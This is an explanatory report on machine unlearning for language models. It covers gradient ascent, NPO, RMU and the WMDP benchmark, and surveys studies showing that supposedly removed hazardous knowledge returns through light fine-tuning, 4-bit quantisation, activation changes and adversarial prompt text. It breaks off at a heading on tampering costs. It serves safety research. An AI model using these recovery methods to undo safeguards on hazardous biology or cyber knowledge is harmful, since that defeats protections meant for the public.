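# Machine unlearning for open-weight models and for diffuse harms such as bias and effects on democracy

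## What is machine unlearning, and which cases was it designed for?

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour and keeps the rest. The surest way to do this is to train a new model without the relevant data, but retraining a large model on request costs far too much, so researchers look for cheaper methods. The first motivation was privacy law, which might require a company to delete one person's data from a model that had already learned from it. Unlearning later became part of AI safety as a way to remove dangerous knowledge. For example, a developer might want a language model that can tutor a biology student but cannot explain how to make influenza deadlier.

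The term "machine unlearning" goes back to a 2015 paper by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang, though work on making simple classifiers forget individual examples is older.

### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers inside the function, usually billions of them, that determine its output for any given input.

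Training sets the model's weights. The developer starts with random weights, runs text through the model and computes a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted each next token. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Gradient descent then works out which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves it slightly that way. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and skills through these small changes.

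Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some of them. Most unlearning methods for language models are fine-tuning with an unusual loss function.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune the model, so it matters who holds them. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, defines open weights as trained weights that anyone may download and run, and reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Claude and GPT are closed-weight models, which means that the company keeps the weights and other people use the model through a website or a programming interface (an API). The company can screen requests, cut off a user or replace the model overnight, but none of these measures affects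 a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computer. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed model by 93 days.

### From one person's data to hazardous knowledge

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to erasure, better known as the right to be forgotten. With some exceptions, they can demand that a company delete their personal data. In a database, this means deleting a row, but the company may already have trained a model on that row.

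*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes how machine-learning researchers came to read Article 17 as covering trained models as well as their training data. That reading is open to dispute. Deleting a whole model over one request would be extreme, because the model also learned from the data of thousands of other people. Retraining it after each request would be nearly as bad. So researchers asked whether they could remove one person's influence and leave the rest of the model intact.

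A model's weights contain no separate record of each document that could be found and deleted. A report published by the European Data Protection Board (2025) compares models to lossy compressors of their training data. The comparison is fair, because training mixes the effects of many documents across many of the same weights. The report treats correcting a person's data as erasing the old data and then adding new data, so the right to rectification is difficult to fulfil for the same reason. It describes the available techniques as early-stage academic research.

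An early attempt at unlearning in language models focused on privacy. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) knew exactly which token sequences they wanted the model to forget, and trained it on them with its usual objective negated to make them less likely. They measured success by how much of a sequence an attacker could still extract by prompting the model with part of it.

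Hazardous knowledge is a vaguer target. A developer can drop a particular paper on virus design from the training data, but a model picks up the general idea of how to synthesise a toxic molecule from many texts, most of them harmless. Almost every unlearning method needs a forget set, which holds examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds examples of what it should keep. In a privacy case the forget set contains everything to be removed, but in a safety case it is only a sample, so the method has to generalise from a few thousand documents to a whole field of knowledge that nobody has written out in full. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) states the demanding aim that the updated system should neither show nor retain any of the knowledge or behaviour in the forget set, and that its performance on unrelated tasks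 should not change.

Changing what a model retains and changing what it shows are separate goals, and much confusion about unlearning comes from treating them as one. Removal means undoing the influence of given training data on the weights. Suppression means making unwanted outputs less likely, whether or not the model still contains the knowledge. Bogen and colleagues illustrate the difference with Spiderman. If a developer deletes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and retrains an image model from scratch, the removal is perfect, but the model may still draw something very like Spiderman because it generalises from the rest of its training data. A model that has learned to decline requests for Spiderman still contains the knowledge but doesn't produce the output.

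Some suppression happens outside the model, in filters that check its answers. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) excludes these filters and uses "unlearning" only for methods that change the weights. This definition is more useful for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads a model can run it without the filter.

### Retraining as the standard

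If the aim is a model that behaves as though it had never seen certain data, the obvious comparison is a model trained without those data. Researchers call retraining from scratch on the retain set the "gold standard", and they have a formal definition of how close to it an unlearning method must come.

Write $D$ for the training data, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for everything else. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, so that $A(D)$ is the original model, and let $U$ be the unlearning algorithm, which takes the original model and the two sets and returns a changed model. Both algorithms involve chance. Training begins from random weights and goes through the data in random order, so two runs on identical data give two different models. It would therefore make no sense to ask whether the unlearned model equals *the* retrained model. The definition compares two probability distributions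 over models: those that retraining might have produced and those that unlearning might produce. In the version that Marino and colleagues give, $U$ is an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearner if, for every measurable set $B$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D_r)\in B]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D);D_f,D_r)\in B]+\delta$$

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged.

The set $B$ can stand for any test that a model either passes or fails. One such test is whether a model correctly completes a particular person's phone number. If retrained models do so by luck 1 per cent of the time, then with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, unlearned models must do so between about 0.90 and 1.11 per cent of the time. The definition is strong because the two rates must be within the same factor of each other on every possible test. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two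 distributions are identical, which researchers call exact unlearning. They call anything looser approximate unlearning.

Nobody can check this directly for a large language model, because estimating the first distribution alone would take many full training runs. Small models allow a closer check. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) trained 100 image classifiers without the forget set and compared the spread of their predictions with that of 100 unlearned classifiers. For larger models, researchers use indirect measures, such as accuracy on the forget set or attacks that infer whether a given example was in the training data.

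A subtler problem with the standard is that it assumes a model's behavior depends only on which data it saw, whereas modern language models are trained in successive stages, each with its own data. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects methods that use only gradients from the forget set. They first proved, for linear regression, that if one model is trained on dataset A and then B, another is trained on B and then A, and both undergo the same unlearning procedure, the gap between their predictions grows exponentially with the number of steps past a certain point. The two models therefore cannot both end up close to the same retrained model.

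They then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in four different orders and unlearned one of the datasets. The loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed by more than 20 per cent depending on the order. Unlearning also tended to be slowest when the model had learned the forget set last. The theorem does not cover methods that also use the retain set. Still, a developer who wants to match a retrained model has to decide which retrained model to match, and the answer may depend on a training history that has little to do with the data being unlearned.

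### Gradient ascent

If gradient descent on a text teaches it, running the procedure backwards on the same text ought to unteach it. This is gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method and an ingredient of many others. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

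where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for the answer in the forget set, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to that answer. This is the ordinary training loss with its sign flipped. Minimising it drives the probability of the forgotten text down.

This loss is a problem because it has no lower bound. Cutting the probability of an answer from one half to one in a hundred lowers the loss by about 3.9. Cutting the probability again, to one in five thousand, lowers the loss by another 3.9, although the model had effectively forgotten the answer already. Zhang and colleagues showed for a simple classifier that the gradient on an already forgotten example stays roughly the same size, so each step changes the weights about as much as the one before. These changes can damage other abilities that depend on the same weights, such as grammar and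 arithmetic.

They call the result catastrophic collapse. They tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictional authors, where the task is to forget some of the authors and remember the others. With gradient ascent alone, the model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero and its answers turned to gibberish. The quality of the forgetting improved briefly and then collapsed too, because it is judged by comparison with a model retrained without the forgotten authors. A retrained model would still answer questions about those authors in sentences, so a model that answers in gibberish is easy to tell apart from it.

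One repair is to add a retain loss, which is ordinary training on the retain set, so that the procedure has to pay for any damage it does there. Another is to change the forget loss so that the pressure fades. The version that Zhang and colleagues propose, negative preference optimisation or NPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

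where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Once the new model gives the answer a far lower probability than the original did, the fraction is near zero, the loss is near zero, and the example stops pushing. With a retain loss added, NPO gave the first reasonable results on forgetting half of the TOFU data, where earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues later tested gradient ascent on small image classifiers, with and without corrective training on the retain set. Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between forget and retain data. If the forget set is drawn at random, for example, a model retrained without it would treat its examples like any other new examples and get most of them right. The chance that the retrained model's accuracy on $n$ such examples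 differs from its general test accuracy by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$, which is under 1.4 per cent for 1,000 examples and a gap of five percentage points. So a method that forces down accuracy on the forget set moves the model away from the retrained one. Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, and different examples are unlearned at different speeds. On one forget set, a few runs did improve forgetting without breaking the model, but they used about a quarter of the compute of full retraining to forget 0.2 per cent of the data.

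Stopping when the loss on the forget set matches a retrained model's does not ensure that the two models behave alike, because models with the same average loss can still respond differently to individual inputs. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) tested this stopping rule on networks that read handwritten digits, using various gradient methods to make them forget one class. At matched loss, the methods produced models that behaved differently from one another, and all of them could differ substantially from the retrained model.

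### RMU, step by step

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the best-known unlearning method in AI safety, targets a model's internal workings rather than its output probabilities. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU scrambles the activations when the text is about a hazardous subject and holds them steady otherwise.

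The procedure begins with two copies of the model, one frozen and one to update. The developer picks a fairly early layer $\ell$ (the seventh in two of the three models that Li and colleagues treated, the fifteenth in the other) and draws a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length one, which stays the same throughout. A constant $c$ stretches it. The forget loss then measures how far the updated model's activations on hazardous text lie from this arbitrary point:

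$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_{x_f\sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t\in x_f}\big\|M_{\mathrm{updated}}(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\big\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $M_{\mathrm{updated}}(t)$ is the vector of activations at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, and $L_f$ is the number of tokens in the text $x_f$. Lowering this loss pushes the activations for every hazardous passage towards the same very large, meaningless vector, and the later layers cannot extract useful information from it. An earlier version of the method steered activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's ignorance. Li and colleagues found that its effect came from the size of the activations and that the direction hardly mattered, so they switched to a random one.

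The retain loss does the opposite job on harmless text. It penalises any drift of the updated model's activations from those of the frozen copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}=\mathbb{E}_{x_r\sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t\in x_r}\big\|M_{\mathrm{updated}}(t)-M_{\mathrm{frozen}}(t)\big\|_2^2\right]$$

Training minimises the two together,

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}$$

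with $\alpha$ setting how much weight the harmless text gets. The settings vary a lot from model to model. For Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, Li and colleagues used $c=6.5$ and $\alpha=1200$; for Yi-34B they used 300 and 350. Only the weights in layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it change, which saves memory, and a run takes a few hundred updates at most. To unlearn two subjects at once, the procedure alternates between them.

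Unlike the loss used in gradient ascent, this forget loss has a lower bound. It reaches zero when the activations equal $c\,\mathbf{u}$, and damaging the model beyond that point cannot reduce it further.

The forget set for biology consisted of PubMed research papers that had also been sources for the test questions. For cybersecurity, it consisted of GitHub passages that another language model had rated at least 9 on a scale of 0 to 10 for practical detail on attacks. Li and colleagues also gathered retain sets of ordinary biology and computer science, but decided not to use them because training on text so close to the forbidden subject tended to restore the knowledge being removed. They used general Wikipedia articles instead, which had drawbacks that are visible in the results.

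### The WMDP benchmark and its first results

To test whether this worked, the same team built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. It cost over $200,000 to develop. Publishing questions about how to build weapons would itself be hazardous, so the test covers related knowledge, such as knowledge that comes before the dangerous step or forms one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. The one model they tested on these scored about the same as it did on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which is some evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge.

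Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is weaker evidence that it could help, because answering questions about a weapon's parts is easier than planning the weapon.

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models. They unlearned biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry, because they were unsure the benefit would justify the damage. They used MMLU, an exam covering dozens of academic subjects, to check how much general knowledge the models kept. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning.

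| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

This was a striking result for 2024. Zephyr's score on hazardous biology fell from well above chance to just above it, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by one point. Three older methods did far worse on the same model. One of them, LLMU, lowered the biology score only to 59.5 and reduced MMLU to 44.7. Zephyr's chemistry score, which nobody had tried to change, stayed at 45.8 under RMU, which suggests that the method affected roughly what it was meant to.

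This is only roughly true, though. The MMLU average hides the drops in the last two columns because each of those subjects is a small part of the exam. Zephyr's virology score fell to the level of chance, even though the questions are introductory ones that a nursing student might ask. Its college biology score fell much less, from 68.1 to 63.2. The damage was greater in subjects closer to the one being removed, as one would expect when the retain set is general Wikipedia text and nothing in it marks where ordinary virology ends and weapons work begins.

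Li and colleagues ran two tests of whether RMU had removed the knowledge or merely suppressed it. First, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read the right answer off a model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. Second, they ran an automated attack that searches for a string of odd-looking text that, when added to a question, gets a model to answer it. The attack worked against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but had produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing. This second test covered only two questions, one from each subject, so it is weak evidence. Li and colleagues also wrote that because RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

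### A method for providers who keep the weights

All of these tests suit an attacker who can send text to a model and read its replies but cannot access the weights. Li and colleagues say they designed for this case, in which a closed-weight provider unlearns the hazardous material just before deploying the model. If a user then tricks the model into dropping its refusals, it has little dangerous knowledge left to reveal. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which could restore the knowledge, but the provider can run the unlearning again before serving the fine-tuned model. To make up for the lost virology knowledge, the provider can also keep the original model available to virologists and security professionals whose identity it has checked.

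Users can continue training an open-weight model after its release, which can undo unlearning. The paper says that unlearning before release would stop people from misusing an open model without further training, but that it does not address relearning in open models. In the team's own trial, further training on the forget set, the data the model was meant to unlearn, brought the cybersecurity scores back up.

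The first doubt about extending unlearning beyond the case it was designed for is whether any change to the weights can last once other people are free to change them again. The second, which also applies to closed models, is that it is hard to say what would go into the forget set for a diffuse harm. For reverse genetics, somebody can write exam questions and collect the papers that answer them. No such collection exists for social bias, meaning systematic differences in how a model describes or treats groups of people, or for a gradual effect on how voters form their opinions. These harms build up from many small tendencies across a model's outputs, and partly from what people and institutions do with those outputs. Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most workable use of unlearning because it deals with specific, identifiable pieces of data, and they doubt that deleting selected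 knowledge can reliably change a model's values.

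## Why does unlearned knowledge return when anyone can change the weights?

Unlearned knowledge can return because most unlearning methods change how a model expresses what it knows but leave much of the knowledge in its weights. A small further change to the weights can then undo the unlearning. Researchers call this relearning, although the model often recovers facts it has not been shown again. Someone who adapts a downloaded model for a customer helpline, or compresses it to fit on a laptop, may accidentally bring back knowledge that the developer thought was gone.

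RMU changes only three fairly early layers, which led its designers to suspect that it mostly obscured knowledge. Unlearning can also take effect in late layers. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's activations on the same text before and after unlearning, in five languages. The activations barely differ through the first two-thirds of the layers, apart from a slightly larger change for Chinese, and then diverge sharply. The model apparently still processes the sensitive material much as before, and only the last layers steer it away from the answer.

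### Behaviour changes faster than knowledge

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a similar pattern, which may explain why a short unlearning run only suppresses knowledge. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on strings of symbols from an artificial grammar. Each symbol in this grammar can expand into any of several pairs of symbols, which act as synonyms, and the symbols in each pair expand in turn until the string is complete. They then fine-tuned the networks on strings that used only some of the synonyms. The other synonyms were absent from the fine-tuning data, but nothing penalised them.

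The networks soon stopped producing the missing synonyms. But when one appeared earlier in a string, the networks still treated it as equivalent to the permitted ones and predicted the next symbol about as well as possible. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. A network trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one behaved similarly.

The two kinds of forgetting also depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each training step:

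$$t_{\text{behaviour}}\propto\frac{1}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{representation}}\propto\frac{1}{\eta^{2}}$$

A steady push would produce the first relation. After $t$ steps in one direction, the weights have moved about $\eta t$, so steps half as large take twice as long to cover the same distance. Luo and colleagues attribute the slower loss of the internal representation to random noise in the updates. Random steps partly cancel each other, so the weights drift only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$, and steps half as large take four times as long. If the learning rate falls by a factor of ten, the behaviour takes ten times as long to disappear and the internal representation a hundred times as long.

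Unlearning methods usually run at low learning rates because higher ones damage the rest of the model. Luo and colleagues also found that a penalty for moving away from the original weights delayed or prevented the loss of the representation. They did not test unlearning methods, but their result suggests that the precautions that protect a model's general abilities may also protect the unwanted knowledge.

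### A test with held-out facts

A model that answers correctly after retraining may have learned the answer from the new data. Deeb and Roger (2024) devised a test that rules this out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* The test uses facts that do not imply one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. Learning that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 does not help a model date a particular earthquake.

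Suppose a developer unlearns 100 such facts and checks each with a four-option question. The original model got 90 right, and the unlearned model gets 25, as it would by guessing. A tester then retrains the unlearned model on 80 of the facts and asks about the other 20. If the developer removed the facts, the retraining cannot help with these 20, and the model should get about 5 right by luck. If the developer only suppressed them, the retraining may undo a general tendency to answer such questions badly, which would bring back the other 20 as well. The original model would get about 18 of the 20 right, so a score of 16 would mean a recovery rate of 16/18, or 89 per cent. Because of lucky guesses, a model that had lost all the facts would still have a recovery rate of about 5/18, or 28 per cent, rather than zero.

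Deeb and Roger also give a formal definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights of the trained model and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has fully removed the answer if and only if

$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose the World Health Organization had started in 1949 and all the training data had reflected that. After complete removal, nobody could tell from the weights which of the two histories the model had learned. The held-out questions are a practical way to estimate this quantity, since a model that answers them well must still contain information about the answers.

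The researchers tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retain data, and training on wrong answers. They used three collections of facts from pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from general text: the years of historical events, questions from academic subjects, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed. In every case, retraining brought the unlearned model to at least 88 per cent of the held-out accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

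That figure applies to unlearning that reduces the model's accuracy on retained knowledge by no more than 5 per cent. On the historical dates, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25 per cent, and retraining still recovered the dates. So the need to keep the model useful cannot be the only reason these methods fail to remove knowledge.

They also checked the test on information they knew was still in the model. They taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83 per cent.

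When the model had learned the birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning of all its layers, RMU again left most of the information recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two methods fell below 35 per cent. A model that had never seen the birthdays could reach 31.2 per cent accuracy after the same retraining, so these two methods seem to have removed nearly everything. This was only one dataset, but it casts doubt on the common practice of testing unlearning on facts added by fine-tuning. TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors, does this and may make unlearning look more durable than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

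A low score on the held-out facts is weaker evidence than a high one, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that recovering some would not recover the rest. The test also does not work for a skill such as programming, which nobody can divide into unrelated facts.

### Forgotten pictures that return

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) compared unlearned image classifiers with retrained ones, using classifiers small enough to train again from scratch. Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual ones because a classifier recognises an ordinary aeroplane whether or not it was trained on that picture, so a correct answer would not show whether unlearning had worked.

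Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on the forgotten pictures to about 50 per cent, close to that of a classifier retrained from scratch without them. The researchers then trained the unlearned classifiers a little further on the retain set alone, which contains none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100 per cent, while the classifier retrained from scratch stayed at about 50 per cent after the same extra training.

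This is the clearest evidence that the unlearned models still contained what they had supposedly lost. If the retained pictures could teach a network to recognise these odd aeroplanes, the retrained classifier would have improved too. The result held for unusual pictures from all ten classes, for a deeper network and for other image collections. When Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retained pictures with new ones of the same kind, the recovery was slightly weaker, which suggests that familiar training data helps restore the unlearned knowledge.

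Their explanation concerns how far unlearning moves the weights. If each weight is one coordinate, a whole model is a point in a space with as many dimensions as it has weights. Write $\theta_P$ for the original model and $\theta_U$ for the unlearned one. The distance between them is

$$\|\theta_P-\theta_U\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i(\theta_{P,i}-\theta_{U,i})^2}$$

The methods that were easiest to reverse had moved the model only a short way. Those that resisted better had generally moved it further.

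Siddiqui and colleagues also looked at the models that lie between the two points. They mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions,

$$\theta(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_P+\lambda\,\theta_U,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1$$

and measured accuracy for each mixture. Between the original and the retrained classifier, performance collapsed partway along the line. Between the original and an easily reversed one, there was no such barrier, so further training had an easy path back. Of the two measures, distance was the better predictor of whether knowledge would return.

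The researchers used this finding to design defences. One adds random noise to all the weights, then repairs the damage by training on the retain set. Another trains on the same data while rewarding distance from the original model. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. A third, which creates a barrier between the two models without moving the weights as far, was less resistant. The most resistant methods also produced the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

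But moving the weights far from their original values does not guarantee removal, because reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, can move them just as far without changing any output. The defence presumably works because noise or forced movement destroys information, and later training only on retained data does not rebuild it. The experiments also had an exact list of what to forget, and no such list exists for hazardous knowledge.

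### Why harmless training can be enough

Language models can also recover unlearned material when trained on other data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel and then fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters. The model reproduced the passage, although the new data did not contain it.

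This is possible because different texts share the same weights, so a training step that makes one text more likely also changes the probability of others. Suppose a small step of size $\eta$ trains the model to give answer $z$ to prompt $v$. To a first approximation, the effect on a different answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\approx\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid v)$$

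Each gradient is the direction to move the weights to make that answer more likely. When the two directions are similar, their product is positive, so training on $z$ also raises the probability of $y$.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this kind of coupling to explain relearning. Unlearning makes answers that contain the forbidden knowledge less likely overall, but it may still leave the correct one more likely than the others. If a harmless text is more strongly coupled to those answers than to the alternatives, training on it can bring them back. The theory covers methods such as gradient ascent and NPO, but only for knowledge acquired through fine-tuning. It therefore leaves out the most important case for safety, because hazardous knowledge mostly comes from pretraining.

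When Yoon and colleagues equalised the amount of training on each collection of text and recorded the highest recovery along the way, related topics lost most of their advantage. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless placeholder Latin restored about as much knowledge as text about the characters. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had seemed to show that texts on the same topic have the strongest coupling, but its collections differed in size, and models received more training on the larger ones.

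Yoon and colleagues then used TOFU to test whether similar topics or similar sentence forms bring back more forgotten knowledge. They made a model unlearn ten fictional authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. They trained it further on either other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, or questions about the full names of different authors, worded almost like the forgotten questions. The second set brought back far more of the forgotten names. With gradient ascent, there was a point at which the first set recovered nothing even after long training, while the second needed only a few updates.

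One plausible explanation is that unlearning taught the model to avoid a certain kind of reply, and that practice in giving such replies removed the avoidance. Rewording the forget set into many different sentence forms before unlearning made the names less likely to return, which fits this explanation. However, the model had learned these facts through fine-tuning, so Deeb and Roger's warning about TOFU applies both to the return of the names and to the rewording that reduced it.

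### Recovery through compression

Unlearned knowledge can even return without further training. People who run open-weight models on their own computers often compress them first by quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values so that it takes fewer bits to store. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested the effect on unlearned models, using BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Models unlearned with methods designed to also protect their usefulness kept an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83 per cent after compression to 4 bits.

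The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the Harry Potter books matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100. Training for the third and fourth models also penalized changes in their predictions on the retain set.

| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain penalty | 13.0 | 75.6 |
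| NPO with retain penalty | 12.4 | 70.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The retrained model did not recover the text, so compression does not create the knowledge. The zeros in the last row show catastrophic collapse. At full precision, the two penalised methods looked slightly better than retraining. A developer who tested only the full-precision model would have had no warning of the effects of compression.

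Rounding explains the result. In the simplest scheme, the gap between neighbouring permitted values is

$$\Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $\max|w|$ is the largest weight in a group, ignoring its sign, and $N$ is the number of bits. Take a group whose largest weight is 200. With 4 bits the gap is 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. If unlearning moved one weight from 3 to 5, compression turns both the old and the new value into zero, and that part of the unlearning is gone. With 8 bits the gap is only about 1.6, and the two values stay distinct. Zhang and colleagues indeed found that compression to 8 bits had little effect.

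The changes are this small because unlearning methods use low learning rates and are designed to preserve everything else. Zhang and colleagues tried larger steps, restricted to the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten text. For gradient ascent with the retain penalty, this cut the score after compression from 75.6 to 16.4. But the results depended heavily on the settings. With a different retain loss, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

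Recovery through compression and recovery through fine-tuning appear to be different effects, although small changes to the weights seem to be behind both. Siddiqui and colleagues found that fine-tuning revived the forgotten pictures in their image classifiers but compression did not. They suggest that language models differ because they have so many more weights that unlearning needs to move each one only slightly. A defence against one kind of recovery may therefore not prevent the other.

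### Unlearning compared with refusal training

Unlearning was supposed to be safer than teaching a model to refuse, because a refusal leaves the knowledge in place for anyone who gets around it. Łucki, Wei and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). They compared the published RMU version with one they unlearned using NPO and one they trained to refuse hazardous questions, trying several ways to recover the answers to the WMDP biology questions. The original model answered 64.4 per cent of these correctly, and guessing would get 25 per cent.

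| Intervention | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| A little further training on harmless text | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Changing activations while the model runs | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Adding text to the prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

The RMU model recovered more knowledge than the refusal-trained model in every test. The NPO model was the most resistant, but NPO had lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.1 to 52.1, while RMU had lowered the score by only one point. With more harmless text, all three versions recovered completely. Changing activations or adding text to the prompt does not change the weights, so the model could not have relearned the answers in those tests.

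The last row also revises an earlier result that had favoured RMU. RMU's designers had run an automated search for text that would make the model reveal the knowledge, and had obtained only gibberish. Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to the way RMU disrupts activations, and it then recovered much of the lost accuracy. They also replicated the earlier finding that the answers are hard to read from RMU's internal activations. The knowledge could still be in the weights, because RMU works by scrambling those activations.

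These scores probably overstate how useful the recovered models would be. The researchers recorded whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability, even if it could not have explained the choice. Łucki and colleagues noticed that some of their prompts recovered most of the benchmark accuracy without restoring the model's ability to converse. Other prompts produced a fluent model whose answers were often wrong and overconfident.

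A small evaluation in 2026 also examined the models' written reasoning. It intervened on the activations of Llama models unlearned with RMU or a variant of it, which turned many wrong answers into right ones. Only 40 to 47 per cent of the recovered answers came with reasoning that supported them. In most other cases the explanation contradicted the chosen option or made no sense. Damage from the unlearning itself was partly responsible, since only about 60 per cent of the answers that had been correct all along had sound reasoning. The samples were small, but the results are a reason to treat a benchmark score as an upper estimate of how much practical help has returned. Even if only the recovered answers with supporting reasoning are counted, far too much knowledge returned for a method that is meant to delete it.

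### How much tampering costs

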